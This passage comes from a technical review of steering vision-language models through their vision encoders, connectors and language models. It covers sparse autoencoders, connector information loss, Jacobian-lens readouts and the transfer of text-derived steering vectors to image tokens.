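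Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, estimated how many features can steer a smaller CLIP model with no language model attached. They set one feature at a time to a high value on all patches and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Of 12,000 features in a late layer, 1,322 passed a threshold that corresponds to spreading the effect evenly over ten words. About 100 sent all the probability to a single concept. The other features either did little or spread their effect over many words. The proportion that can steer LLaVA could be higher, because CLIP classifies pictures with a separate summary token, whereas LLaVA's connector reads the patches. A feature that never affects the summary token could still affect the language model.

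### Features that a text encoder can name

An autoencoder's features have no labels, and its reconstruction errors slightly degrade the encoder. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by training a CLIP model whose output is sparse from the start. The model widens the final projection 72-fold, to 55,296 numbers, and applies a ReLU. In the version used for steering, about 0.5% of the numbers are nonzero for a typical input. The image and text encoders share these features, so running a word through the text encoder shows which features to change in a picture.

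They connected this encoder to Llama 3.1 8B through a two-layer MLP. They trained the MLP alone first, then together with the language model. The resulting model did about as well on four benchmarks of questions about images as the same design with an ordinary CLIP encoder.

Qin and colleagues tested steering on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. For each image, they zeroed the K features that the true label activates most, set the top K features of a random other label to a fixed strength, and asked for the main subject. A sentence-embedding model then scored how close the answer was to each label. The answers moved away from the true label and towards the new one, but the outputs also began to break down. The researchers tracked this breakdown by counting abnormally long answers, which became much more common at high strengths as K grew. They settled on a strength of 2.0 with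 one or two features, which steered well and did little damage. Counting long answers probably understates the damage, because it leaves out short wrong answers.

The MLP likely explains the breakdown. Each sparse feature feeds the hidden units through its own column of W₁, so boosting K features at strength s adds s times the sum of K columns to their input. When s or K is large, the hidden units receive inputs unlike any in training, and the language model then gets image tokens that it was not trained to process.

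### Passing through and adding on the far side

Both experiments show that a connector can pass on an edit in a form the language model uses. They don't show that the same vector would work if added after the connector. In LLaVA, it couldn't be added there, because d_k has 1,024 numbers and the image tokens have 4,096. Murphy and Brostow's steering of Qwen3-VL patches with pulled-back vectors doesn't show this either, since those edits also enter before the connector.

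It's also unclear whether any fixed vector added after the connector could replace the edit, because an MLP connector's Jacobian varies from patch to patch. A very large strength hides this variation, because once αd_k is much longer than the patch feature, the MLP receives almost the same input for every patch and produces almost the same image token. The model then names the concept because the edit has replaced the picture. The knife example is better evidence of a shift, because LLaVA still described the board and the strawberries.

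One could settle this for a given feature by adding the encoder edit's average effect on the image tokens to unedited image tokens, then comparing the model's answers with those it gives under the encoder edit.

### What connectors lose

An encoder edit can fail simply because the connector discards its direction. Li and colleagues measured what connectors do to image features in general, using LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. Their first measure compares neighbours. For each image x, they find the k most similar images before the connector and the k most similar after it, and compute the share that appears in both lists:

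R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k

On three sets of everyday images, LLaVA and Idefics2 kept around half of the neighbours, and LLaVA's best result was 61.6% at k = 100. Qwen2.5-VL kept only about a tenth. To test whether the reshuffling did any harm, Li and colleagues then searched a collection of photos of 200 bird species for others showing the same species as a given photo.

| Model | Neighbours kept, bird photos | Same species in top 5, before connector | Same species in top 5, after connector |
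|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 40% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | 39% | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 11.7% | 26.4% |

Qwen, the model that lost the most neighbours, more than doubled its success at finding the right species. Li and colleagues suspect this is because its developers kept training the encoder together with the connector, so the encoder's output features never had to be useful on their own for comparing images.

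A connector can change which images are nearest neighbours without losing concept directions. The matrix W = diag(2, 0.1), used earlier, shows this with three images at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3). Before W is applied, the second image is the first one's nearest neighbour. W moves the second to (2, 0) and the third to (0, 0.3), so the third becomes the nearest. But W is invertible, so no information is lost, and it maps a steering vector along the second coordinate to a single fixed direction, at a tenth of its original length.

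Conversely, a connector could completely delete a concept that accounts for a tenth of a percent of the variation between images and hardly change which images are neighbours. Neighbour overlap is therefore a poor guide to which steering vectors will survive the connector.

Li and colleagues' second measure comes closer to measuring information loss. They trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's patch features from the connector's output. The average error on COCO photos was 0.09 for LLaVA, 0.80 for Idefics2 and 1.07 for Qwen2.5-VL. In LLaVA and Idefics2, the quarter of images with the lowest error got better captions than the quarter with the highest, scoring 87 against 74 in LLaVA and 66 against 41 in Idefics2. Qwen2.5-VL showed almost no difference.

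The comparison between models is much weaker. Li and colleagues used a small MLP to reconstruct LLaVA's features and large transformers for the other two models. When they also tried a transformer on LLaVA, the error was four to five times the MLP's, although the connector was the same. They concede that they can't tell how much of the error comes from the connector and how much from the reconstruction network. They had standardised the features, so if the error is an average over coordinates, always guessing the average patch would score about 1. Qwen2.5-VL's error was above 1, which makes it quite plausible that the reconstruction network is to blame.

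Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models*, measured compression without any reconstruction. They collect the patch vectors vᵢ from 100 COCO images, form the matrix (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ, scale it so that its eigenvalues λⱼ add up to 1, and compute the Von Neumann entropy

H = −Σⱼ λⱼ log λⱼ

If the log is natural, e^H is roughly the number of directions the vectors use. Before the connector, H was 4.84, which gives about 126 directions.

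| Connector | H after training | H with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 2.48 (about 12 directions) | 4.82 |
| Two-layer MLP | 2.04 (about 8) | 4.82 |
| C-Abstractor, which uses convolutions | 3.59 (about 36) | 7.49 |

Training makes connectors concentrate the image tokens along few directions. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as the removal of redundant detail, but lower entropy doesn't have to mean lost information. The invertible W above would also lower H for vectors spread evenly over its two inputs, because it stretches one coordinate more than the other. The paper's entropy formula also doesn't subtract the average vector first, so a large constant shared by all image tokens would lower H, even though it cancels out of any steering vector. In practice, trained connectors probably have very uneven gains, so some directions need a much stronger push in the encoder than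 others.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether image tokens resemble the word vectors for what they show. They selected the image tokens most similar to an object's word vector and measured how well these covered the object's location in the picture, on a scale from 0 to 1. LLaVA's connector scored 0.065 with random weights, 0.142 after its first training stage and 0.152 after the second. A word's input vector therefore represents the object poorly at the point where image tokens enter the language model.

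### The same concepts on both sides

Measures of overall geometry can't show what happens to a particular concept. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to render sets of street scenes that differ in a single respect, with objects 5 to 50 metres away. The scenes in a set differ in whether a pedestrian or traffic barrel is present, how many there are (up to four), whether a truck's left or right blinker is on, which side of the road a pedestrian walks on, or whether a pedestrian or bicycle faces left or right. They then trained linear probes on every encoder layer, the connector's output and every language-model layer of six small models.

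At up to 20 metres, probes for presence were nearly perfect from the later encoder layers, through the connector, to the end of the language model. For counting, accuracy dipped slightly at the connector in two models, Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5, then recovered inside the language model. Both language models get all their information about the picture through the connector, so it can't have destroyed information that later layers recover. It must have put the count into a form that a linear probe on averaged tokens decodes less accurately. The most serious problem was with orientation, for which InternVL3.5's connector was a strong bottleneck, though the other connectors were not. But all six models answered the orientation questions no better than chance, so avoiding a bottleneck at the connector wasn't enough to produce correct answers.

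The language model can also receive information and not use it. When the truck was 5 metres away, a probe on InternVL3.5's last layer identified the active blinker 99.9% of the time, but the model answered correctly only 50% of the time. So if an encoder edit leaves the answer unchanged, that doesn't prove the connector blocked the edit.

Theodoridis and colleagues trained each probe separately, so high accuracy before and after the connector means only that a readout direction exists on each side. The connector need not map a steering vector for the concept on one side to a useful one on the other. They steered with their probe directions only inside the language model, usually at the earliest layer where the probe worked well. Adding the direction for "no pedestrian" or "no barrel" succeeded in 94% to 100% of the usable cases. Changing one barrel into two worked in 43% to 71%, excluding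 a driving model that often gave stock replies. These rates are generous because a case counted as a success if any of five strengths worked. Still, they show that vectors found in the language model itself can be strong, and the same images would be good for comparing those vectors with encoder edits.

### Steering the encoder or the language model

The most direct comparison of the two sides comes from speech recognition. In *SALSA*, Yegorova, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) study models in which an audio encoder feeds a language model through a connector. Pairs of recordings that differ in only one respect are hard to find, so the researchers learn one steering vector per layer by gradient descent on the transcription loss, keeping all the model's weights frozen. The gradients pass back through the language model and the connector, so training favours vectors that the connector passes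 on well.

With 2,000 training recordings, encoder vectors cut Qwen2-Audio-7B's word error rate from 28.6% to 15.8% on sentences repeated by young children. On Russian, the rate fell from 87.5% to 24.7%, and to 28.3% with only 200 recordings. Granite-Speech-3.3-8B's rate fell from 27.9% to 14.5% on the same children's sentences, although its connector is a Q-Former, which mixes positions. More data made results worse on conversations between children and a virtual science tutor, where Qwen2-Audio's error rate fell from 30.5% to 24.9% with 500 recordings but rose to 38.7% with 2,000.

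Yegorova and colleagues then compared steering the encoder, the language model, and both, using Qwen2-Audio and the children's sentences. Encoder vectors did far better than language-model vectors. The latter helped a little but soon stopped improving with more data. Steering both matched encoder-only steering when there was little data and fell behind when there was more. They suggest that the extra vectors interfere with the language model's existing knowledge. But training could have set those vectors to zero and matched the encoder-only result, so overfitting or poor optimisation is at least as good an explanation.

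Steering worked best in the encoder's later layers, except for Twi, a Ghanaian language that neither the encoder nor the language model had seen in training. For Twi, steering the earlier layers worked better. The encoder's advantage may well be specific to this kind of task. Children's voices cause problems in the part of the model that processes sound, so it makes sense to correct those problems there. For a behaviour such as refusing a request, the language model seems a more natural place to intervene.

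Research on hallucination, where a model describes things that aren't in the picture, has also steered both the vision encoder and the language model of one system. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) observe that about 15% of image features change a lot when they add mild noise to the picture. Averaging the features over many noisy copies reduces hallucination, but it is slow and loses detail. Their method, VTI, captures the effect of averaging in a set of vectors. They hide random patches of an image several times, average the encoder's activations over these versions, and subtract the activations for the intact image. The first principal component of these differences over 50 images gives a direction for each layer and patch position, which they add throughout the encoder. For the language model, they extract a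 second set of vectors from pairs of accurate and hallucinated captions.

With both sets of vectors applied, accuracy on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present rose from 79.8% to 86.5% in LLaVA-1.5, from 76.3% to 81.8% in InstructBLIP and from 83.5% to 85.2% in Qwen-VL. In free captions, the encoder vectors did more to reduce the share of mentioned objects that were invented, the language-model vectors did more to reduce the share of captions with any invented object, and using both worked best. The two sides therefore complement each other here, unlike in the speech results. But Liu and colleagues use each set of vectors only on the side it came from and never carry one across the connector.

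The caption results need some caution. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) re-examines VTI and finds that it changes how likely the end-of-text token is relative to other tokens, which affects output length. A shorter caption has fewer chances to mention something that isn't in the image. Caption length doesn't affect the results on yes-or-no questions.

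Some newer methods for reducing hallucination intervene in the language model rather than the encoder. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) adds its vector between the model's layers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) works on the residual stream, using autoencoders that account for whether an activation belongs to an image token or a word token.

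## Jacobian methods that trace words back through the connector

Steering an encoder requires a useful direction in it. The experiments described so far found directions using sparse features, altered images or gradient descent on labelled data. Jacobian methods instead start from a word that the language model can output and use the model's derivatives to compute which change in an image patch would make that word more likely. They require no pictures of the concept and give a direction for every token in the vocabulary.

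### The Jacobian lens in a text model

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They developed it for text, using Claude.

Take a layer ℓ, and let h_ℓ(p) be the activation there at position p. Run the model on a passage of ordinary text, and differentiate the final activation at some position q with respect to h_ℓ(p). This gives a matrix that tells how a small change at p alters what the model is about to write at q. A language model reads from left to right, so the change can only reach position p itself and later ones. The J-lens sums the matrices over all of these positions, which means it counts effects on anything the model might still write, and not just on the next word. It then averages over positions p and over many passages x:

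J_ℓ = average over x and p of Σ_{q ≥ p} ∂h_L(q) / ∂h_ℓ(p)

The average should cancel whatever is peculiar to one passage and keep the effect that a change usually has. The last step is the backward rule. If u holds a word's output weights, the word's J-lens vector at layer ℓ is

v = J_ℓᵀu

For the normalisation just before the output, the J-lens multiplies the learned gains into u and treats the division by the activation's length as a constant.

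Because u is fixed, v is the average gradient of the word's score uᵀh_L(q), summed over later positions. A single word therefore needs only one backward pass per passage. The full matrix is only worth computing if you want vectors for thousands of words.

The same vector v works for both reading and steering. To read an activation h, one computes vᵀh for every token and ranks the tokens by this score. Gurnee and colleagues used such rankings to find intermediate reasoning steps that did not appear in the model's answers. To steer, one adds v to h. As with other pulled-back readouts, this raises the word's score but does not necessarily reproduce the change that a real example of the concept would cause.

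### V-Lens

Huang and Wang extend the J-lens to models that take in images. Their Multimodal Concept Lens, or MC-Lens (November 2026), consists of L-Lens for the language model and V-Lens for the vision encoder. The V-Lens matrix for encoder layer ℓ is

J_ℓ = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/|Pᵢ|) Σ_{p ∈ Pᵢ} Σ_{q ∈ Qᵢ} ∂h_L(q) / ∂e_ℓ(p)

Here i runs over N examples, each with an image, a question and an answer. Pᵢ is the set of patches, Qᵢ is the set of text positions in the language model, and e_ℓ(p) is the encoder's activation at patch p. The derivative runs from the language model's last layer back through all its layers and the connector into the encoder. The matrix has one row for each number in a language-model activation and one column for each number in an encoder activation, so Jᵀu has the encoder's width. This gives every word a direction in the encoder, even though the encoder has no vocabulary. The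 same formula works for points inside the connector.

The condition q ≥ p no longer applies, because patches and text tokens belong to different sequences. As in the original J-lens code, the sum skips the first 16 positions and the last one. Every patch counts equally, so one matrix covers the whole image. In the language model, image tokens would dominate a plain average, so L-Lens averages separately over image tokens, text tokens and the template tokens that separate parts of the prompt, then weights the three groups equally.

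Reading images takes one more step. When Huang and Wang applied the lens directly, almost every picture gave the same top words, such as "photo" and "image". They put this down to a large component that all image activations share. To remove it, they average the activations for a set of ordinary photographs into a reference state μ, and read the difference from that:

score = uᵀ Norm[ J_ℓ(h − μ) ]

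In a model with RMSNorm, dividing by the length doesn't affect the ranking, so the correction amounts to subtracting from each word's score the score it gets on an average picture. For activations averaged over the whole image in layer 32 of Qwen3-VL-8B's language model, the correction raised the share of pictures whose object name reached the top ten from 0.8% to 69.5%. When Huang and Wang instead took each word's best score at any single position, the correction lowered the share from 6.3% to 1.6%. Steering needs no reference state, because v depends only on J and u.

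### Reading words in the encoder

For their main test of visual readouts, Huang and Wang showed 128 photos of 32 kinds of object to Qwen3-VL-8B, with no question. The objects' names became easier to read towards the end of the encoder and stayed about as readable through the connector. They became harder to read at the start of the language model, then easier again, and were more readable in its later layers than in the encoder.

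The first layers of the language model probably still carry information about the object despite the dip, since later layers recover it. Part of the dip may come from the lens, because image tokens get only a third of the weight in L-Lens, while the lenses for the encoder and the connector average over patches alone. Fitting a lens to the image tokens alone would show how much of the dip remains.

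V-Lens can also be applied to one patch at a time. In a kitchen scene, Huang and Wang coloured each patch by whichever of a few object names scored highest, and "banana", "apple" and "cup" matched the right objects. With colour words, "blue" marked the bowl. In a desk scene, the top word for the patches of a plant pot was "cup" at encoder layer 18 and "plant" at layer 25. Words for materials were more scattered. The maps are lenient because the only candidates were words picked for the scene, and a patch was coloured as long as its winning word ranked in the top 10,000 of the vocabulary.

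### Following a connector through training

Huang and Wang also used the lens to study how a connector changes during training. They joined a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen language model, Gemma-2-9B-it, through an MLP with random weights, and trained the MLP on image captions for 12,000 steps. At each checkpoint they compared the average activation for a picture, h_I, with the average activation for a text that names a concept, h_T. They took both averages from the same layer of the language model and subtracted each one's own reference state.

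| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state cosine (baseline) | cos(h_I, h_T) |
| J-state cosine | cos(Bᵀh_I, Bᵀh_T) |
| Reconstruction coverage | 1 − ‖h_I − Bβ‖² / ‖h_I‖² |

The columns of B are the J-lens vectors of several words for the concept, scaled to length one, and β holds the non-negative weights that best reconstruct h_I from them. A good measure should give higher values for "kayak" on pictures of kayaks than on pictures of blenders. Huang and Wang therefore counted how often a picture of the right object scored higher than a picture of a different object, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

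All the measures began near chance. During training, both Jacobian measures separated the right pictures from the wrong ones increasingly reliably, and reconstruction coverage was the most reliable by the end. The plain cosine stayed close to chance throughout, although the model's captions kept improving.

Huang and Wang fitted the lens at the final checkpoint and used it for all the earlier ones, which favours late checkpoints. This bias is probably small, because the language model's weights never changed. The weak baseline is a more serious problem. Multiplying by Bᵀ removes everything unrelated to the concept's words, but multiplying by the raw output weights would do that too, without any Jacobian, so comparing the two would show what the Jacobian adds. The result still gives another reason not to judge the match between text and images by the cosine of whole activations.

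In one example from the same run, a picture showed a cup on the left and a book on the right. Both names became readable early in training, but "book" ranked higher whichever object the question asked about. The name of the object in question ranked higher only at later checkpoints. A concept can thus be readable past a connector before the model can select it in response to a question.

### Interventions in the language model

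Huang and Wang used V-Lens only to read representations, and made all their interventions in the language model with L-Lens vectors. In a typical test, they show Qwen3-VL-8B the Canadian flag, ask for the country's capital, and try to make the model answer as if the flag were Australian.

The simplest edit comes from Gurnee and colleagues. It expresses the activation in terms of the vectors for "Canada" and "Australia" and swaps the two coefficients. This changed the answer when the question asked for the country, but when it asked for the capital the model still answered "Ottawa". A broader edit also runs the model on the Australian flag and copies part of that activation across:

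h′ = (I − P)h_Canada + P h_Australia

P projects onto the span of a set of J-lens vectors for the two countries. With 25 vectors per country, the answer became "Canberra".

The results depended heavily on the choice of vectors. One kind of set contained forms of the country's name, such as "Canadian" and the Chinese word for Canada. Another came from a greedy search of the whole vocabulary for the vectors that best rebuilt the difference between the country's activation and the average for other countries. Across 50 flags, five greedy vectors per country redirected nearly every capital, while about eight name vectors redirected fewer than half.

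This is closer to a transplant than to steering, since it needs the activation from a run on the target image. The greedy search selects vectors that capture as much of that activation as possible, so some of its success must come from copying more of it. A useful control would be to use the same number of directions chosen without a Jacobian, such as principal components. Huang and Wang also tried an edit more like ordinary steering, which removes the source country's component and adds the average of the target's vectors, but it became less reliable as the greedy sets grew.

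These experiments are good evidence that the language model uses information along J-lens directions. They don't test whether a vector added in the encoder gets through the connector.

### Vectors added to image patches

Murphy and Brostow (November 2026) ran that test on Qwen3-VL-2B. They differentiated the model's final activation at the position that predicts the answer, and followed the derivative back through the patch merger to the encoder's last block. They averaged the derivative over patches, two prompts that ask for a one-word name, and photos that show none of the test objects.

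| | Output positions | Differentiated back to | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | the same position and all later ones | a layer of the language model | positions and texts |
| V-Lens | all text positions | any encoder layer | patches and examples |
| Qwen3-VL patch vectors | the answer position | the last encoder block | patches, prompts and photos |

To turn a dog into an elephant, they take the difference δ = v_elephant − v_dog and add it to every patch x:

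x′ = x + a r δ/‖δ‖

Here r is the median length of a patch vector, and a is a strength tuned on other object classes. The test used 24 pairs of objects with 30 photos each. With these native vectors, Qwen3-VL named the new object 99.0% of the time.

In the test with two dogs side by side, the native vector also worked on half the picture every time and changed only that half. The vector is an average over all patches, so it contains no location. It works locally because the merger keeps patches in their places and the question specifies which half the language model should describe.

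For comparison, Murphy and Brostow pasted a real photo of the new object into one half, which succeeded only 90% of the time. The vector therefore has a stronger effect on the answer than ordinary visual evidence does. This makes sense, because they built v_elephant to raise the score of "elephant" at the answer position, and the test counts how often the answer is "elephant".

The 99% result is therefore strong evidence that a vector can cross the merger and control the answer, but weaker evidence that the patches now represent an elephant as a photo of one would. Asking about other attributes, such as whether the object has legs, is a better test of the second claim. Murphy and Brostow did this with vectors rotated in from text models.

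### Large pushes and a linear approximation

Murphy and Brostow tested how well the linear approximation behind the J-lens holds for large changes to the activations in 19 text models. They scaled J-lens vectors to the median activation norm and added them about halfway through the network, at every position after the first 16. In 18 of the models, this made the chosen word the top prediction for at least 92% of the 300 words tested. In Qwen3-8B, it did so for only 52%, but adding the vectors about three quarters of the way through raised this to 98.7%.

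They also used the J-lens to predict side effects, meaning how much a push towards one word raises or lowers every other word. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured changes, which is surprisingly good for a push as large as the activation itself.

An encoder layer is further from the output than the middle of a language model, so the errors that Yan and colleagues measured in a text model may well be larger in an encoder. Huang and Wang describe one attempted remedy, the R-Lens of Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026). It replaces ordinary gradients with coefficients from relevance propagation, a technique that divides an output among the inputs that contributed to it. In text models, the R-Lens reduced the number of irrelevant words in readouts from early layers, and it could be worth trying in encoders.

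### Effects that cancel in the average

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive the averaging. If d is a push of length one, its effect under the averaged Jacobian is a product of three factors:

‖J d‖ = a(d) · ρ_τ(d) · ρ_c(d)

The factor a is the average size of the model's response to d, ρ_τ is the fraction that remains after averaging the response over later positions, and ρ_c is the fraction of this that remains after averaging over contexts. For example, suppose a push causes a response of size 10, half of which cancels between positions, and nine tenths of the rest cancels between contexts. The lens gives it a value of 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A push with a response of size 1 that is identical across positions and contexts gets a value of 1, twice as much.

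The formula holds for any model because the factors are defined to multiply to ‖J d‖. Ostrow and colleagues also measured the factors on unseen text in four open language models. The leading directions of the J-lens had larger and more consistent effects than random directions.

In V-Lens, effects can also cancel between patches. For example, a direction that means "something is here" should make the word "left" more likely for patches on the left of the picture and "right" more likely for patches on the right, so its average over all patches favours neither word. This should affect words for places and spatial relations more than names of objects, but all the steering results for patches concern objects. Murphy and Brostow's patch vectors avoid cancellation between output positions by using only one, which limits them to targeting the first token of the answer.

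Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that keep effects the ordinary average removes, by multiplying the effect at a distance of τ tokens by e^(−iωτ) before averaging. Setting ω = 0 gives the J-lens, and larger values of ω pick out effects that alternate from token to token, as grammatical ones might. So far they have tested these lenses only on an artificial prediction task.

An average can also give too much weight to noise. Yan and colleagues measured the size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small minority of pairs accounted for most of the total. These were mainly pairs linking a position to itself or a close neighbour, and pairs involving the few positions that affect many others or are affected by many. They then built the lens from only the strongest pairs and measured how often intermediate concepts appeared among its top ten words.

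| Pairs used | Recall of intermediate concepts |
|---|---|
| all | 18.7 |
| strongest 50% | 18.6 |
| strongest 20% | 22.1 |
| strongest 10% | 22.0 |
| strongest 1% | 16.5 |

The scores are averages over six tasks. The 20% filter gave no improvement on questions that need multi-step reasoning. Something similar may well hold for images, where many patches show only background. The filter would be easy to apply to V-Lens.

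Ostrow and colleagues also reject Yan and colleagues' account of the J-lens as a best linear fit. That account assumes normally distributed activations, but real transformers have a few activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Yan and colleagues measured the resulting error. However, both groups studied only text models, so the size of the error for image patches is unknown.

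### One token per vector

Each J-lens vector belongs to one token, and many concepts have no single token of their own. In Qwen3-VL's vocabulary, "bicycle" after a space is a single token, but without the space it splits into "b" and "icycle". Four of the 50 countries in Huang and Wang's flag tests had no complete single-token name. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) address this in text models with Concept Lens. As Huang and Wang describe it, the method proposes whole names as candidates, uses a fixed prompt to get an activation for each, and compares these with the activation under study.

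Even a concept with its own token may be spread over many other tokens. For the Canadian flag, the greedy search gave a large weight to "maple", which ranked 116th in the readout. It also gave weight to the fragments ".c" and "bc", which ranked 865th and 7,376th. Such sets of tokens can be useful for editing an activation even if they don't describe it cleanly.

Behaviours are harder still, because no single token stands for refusing a request or describing a picture cautiously. In principle, u can be any readout direction at the output, such as the weights of a probe that detects refusals, and the pullback works the same way. But the steering tests described here used names of things rather than behaviours. Huang and Wang also acknowledge that words only partly capture visual properties such as shape and texture.

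### What the lens leaves out

The J-lens finds directions that affect the output, but a model can also represent a great deal that hardly affects it. Suppose one coordinate of an activation varies enormously but has no effect on later layers, while another barely varies but determines the answer. The Jacobian is zero along the first coordinate, despite its large variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove more generally that a direction chosen by averaging Jacobians can account for any share of the activations' variance, large or small. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in Claude, the part of an activation they could build from a few J-lens vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

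The lens also doesn't find everything that affects the output. Huang and Wang tested this with the flags and a plain grey image. When they copied the country's components, with 35 greedy vectors, into a run on the grey image, the model named the right capital about 85% of the time. But removing the same components from the original run seldom broke the answer, and only 15% of cases passed both tests. The information must usually have been elsewhere in the model too.

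*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives similar evidence from text models. According to Huang and Wang, the study split activations into the part that J-lens vectors could rebuild and the remainder, then swapped each part between runs in which the model accepted an answer supplied in the prompt and runs in which it didn't. In Llama and Qwen, swapping the remainder lowered the acceptance rate, but swapping the J-lens part didn't change it. So the encoder may still represent a concept, and the language model may still use it, even if the word doesn't appear in a V-Lens readout.

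### Singular vectors instead of words

One way to avoid the vocabulary is to ask which pushes at one layer cause the largest change at another, whatever that change means. The answer is the Jacobian's leading right singular vectors, the input directions with the highest gains. They are closely related to the J-lens. As Ostrow and colleagues show, each word's vector is a weighted mixture of them:

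v = Σᵢ σᵢ (aᵢᵀu) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the i-th input direction, aᵢ is the output direction it maps to, and σᵢ is its gain. A word's vector therefore has larger components along high-gain input directions whose output directions resemble the word's output weights.

The top singular vector can be found without computing the full Jacobian J. The procedure starts with a random vector d, computes Jᵀ(Jd) by automatic differentiation, rescales the result to length one, and repeats until the vector stops changing. Running it on several vectors at once, while keeping them perpendicular, gives further singular vectors. The procedure works between any two points in the network, so the source could be an image patch and the target a middle layer of the language model.

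The drawback is that the resulting vectors have no labels, so someone has to try both adding and subtracting each one to see what the model does, because a singular vector's sign is arbitrary. A large change in the target layer also isn't necessarily useful, since a vector that makes the output incoherent can have a very high gain.

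## Experiments that reuse one modality's vectors on another's tokens

Once image tokens are inside the language model, a steering vector made from sentences can be added to them without a Jacobian or fitted map to convert it. This would be very convenient if it worked, because contrasting sentences are much easier to collect than pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, and several text models already have public sparse autoencoders that provide ready-made directions.

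Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that reusing one modality's vectors on another's tokens often works for colours, emotions, refusals and several other concepts, but their designs vary. Some steer only the image tokens, while others also steer the words of the prompt, and only some compare the text vector with one native to the other modality.

### From a text-only model to the multimodal model built on it

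Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took vectors from text-only language models and added them to multimodal models built on those language models. They transferred vectors from Gemma-2-2B to PaliGemma2-3B, from Gemma-2-9B to PaliGemma2-10B, and from Llama-3.1-8B to Idefics3-8B.

Their simplest demonstration uses a plain yellow-orange picture. They took the direction for "red" from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B and added it to PaliGemma2-10B's image tokens at layer 20. As they increased the strength, the model's preferred answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then, above a strength of 75, to red. The intermediate step suggests that the vector combined with the picture's colour instead of overwriting it.

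The rest of the study tries to make the models more accurate. For each of four visual concepts (spatial relations, counting, attributes and entities), Gan and colleagues wrote a small set of sentences and marked one anchor word in each that expresses the concept. They then made vectors in three ways:

- **Mean shift** subtracts the average activation of the other words in the same sentences from the average activation of the anchor words.
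- **Linear probing** trains a classifier to separate the same two groups of words. There are far fewer sentences than dimensions, so they first reduce the activations to half as many principal components as there are sentences, then map the classifier's weights back to full width.
- **Sparse autoencoders** supply the features that respond most to the anchor words. A language model, o3-mini, discards the irrelevant ones, and the rest are averaged. Fewer than ten features per concept survived, out of 16,000 or 32,000.

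A vector made this way represents a topic. It separates words about spatial relations from other words, but it doesn't favour "left" over "right". Gan and colleagues therefore tested whether the vector helps a model answer questions on that topic correctly. They chose the layer and strength using 500 to 600 questions from the CV-Bench benchmark and tested on another 150. The table gives the percent accuracy with mean-shift vectors.

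| Model and task | Unsteered | Text tokens steered | Image tokens steered | Both steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B, spatial relations | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B, spatial relations | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B, spatial relations | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| PaliGemma2-3B, counting | 59.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B, counting | 63.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 63.3 |
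| Idefics3-8B, counting | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 60.7 |

Steering the text tokens tests only whether a vector still works after multimodal training, while steering the image tokens also tests whether it works on another modality. Most of the gain on spatial relations came from steering the text tokens. In Idefics3, each token attends only to earlier ones, so steering a question that follows the picture can't change the image tokens, yet accuracy rose by 6.7 points. This is decent evidence that a vector can still work after multimodal training, but much weaker evidence that it works on image tokens. For counting, steering the image tokens did slightly better than steering the text tokens, but the gains amount to two to four questions out of 150, which could easily be chance.

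The preprint's abstract attributes gains of up to 7.3 points on spatial relations and 3.3 on counting to mean shift, as does the final version that Gan, Fu and colleagues (2026) published under the same title at ACL, a language-processing conference. In the preprint's detailed results, however, the 3.3-point gain came from a sparse autoencoder vector, and mean shift's best gain on counting was 2.7 points. Two much larger gains come from other datasets. A probe vector raised PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy by 15.8 points on photos of household objects in simple arrangements. Mean shift raised Idefics3's counting accuracy by 34.2 points, from 59.8% to 94.0%, on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes.

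These are the best results from different methods and models. Averaged over three models and five new datasets, mean shift gained 7.6 points, sparse autoencoder vectors 6.0 and probes 3.9, while an instruction in the prompt gained 1.0. Gan and colleagues kept the layer and strength from CV-Bench for these tests, which makes the improvement more convincing. But they used a few questions from each new dataset to decide whether to steer the text tokens, the image tokens or both, so the 34.2 points may have come from steering text tokens alone.

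It's also unclear how specific the vectors are. On CLEVR, all three kinds of counting vector raised Idefics3's accuracy by more than 24 points, and on CV-Bench the vector for attributes improved PaliGemma2-3B's answers about spatial relations. Perhaps adding any vector of the right size makes these models rely more on the picture, which could be tested with random vectors tuned the same way. Gan and colleagues also leave vectors extracted from images to future work, so recovery can't be calculated.

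### Six emotions from stories and faces

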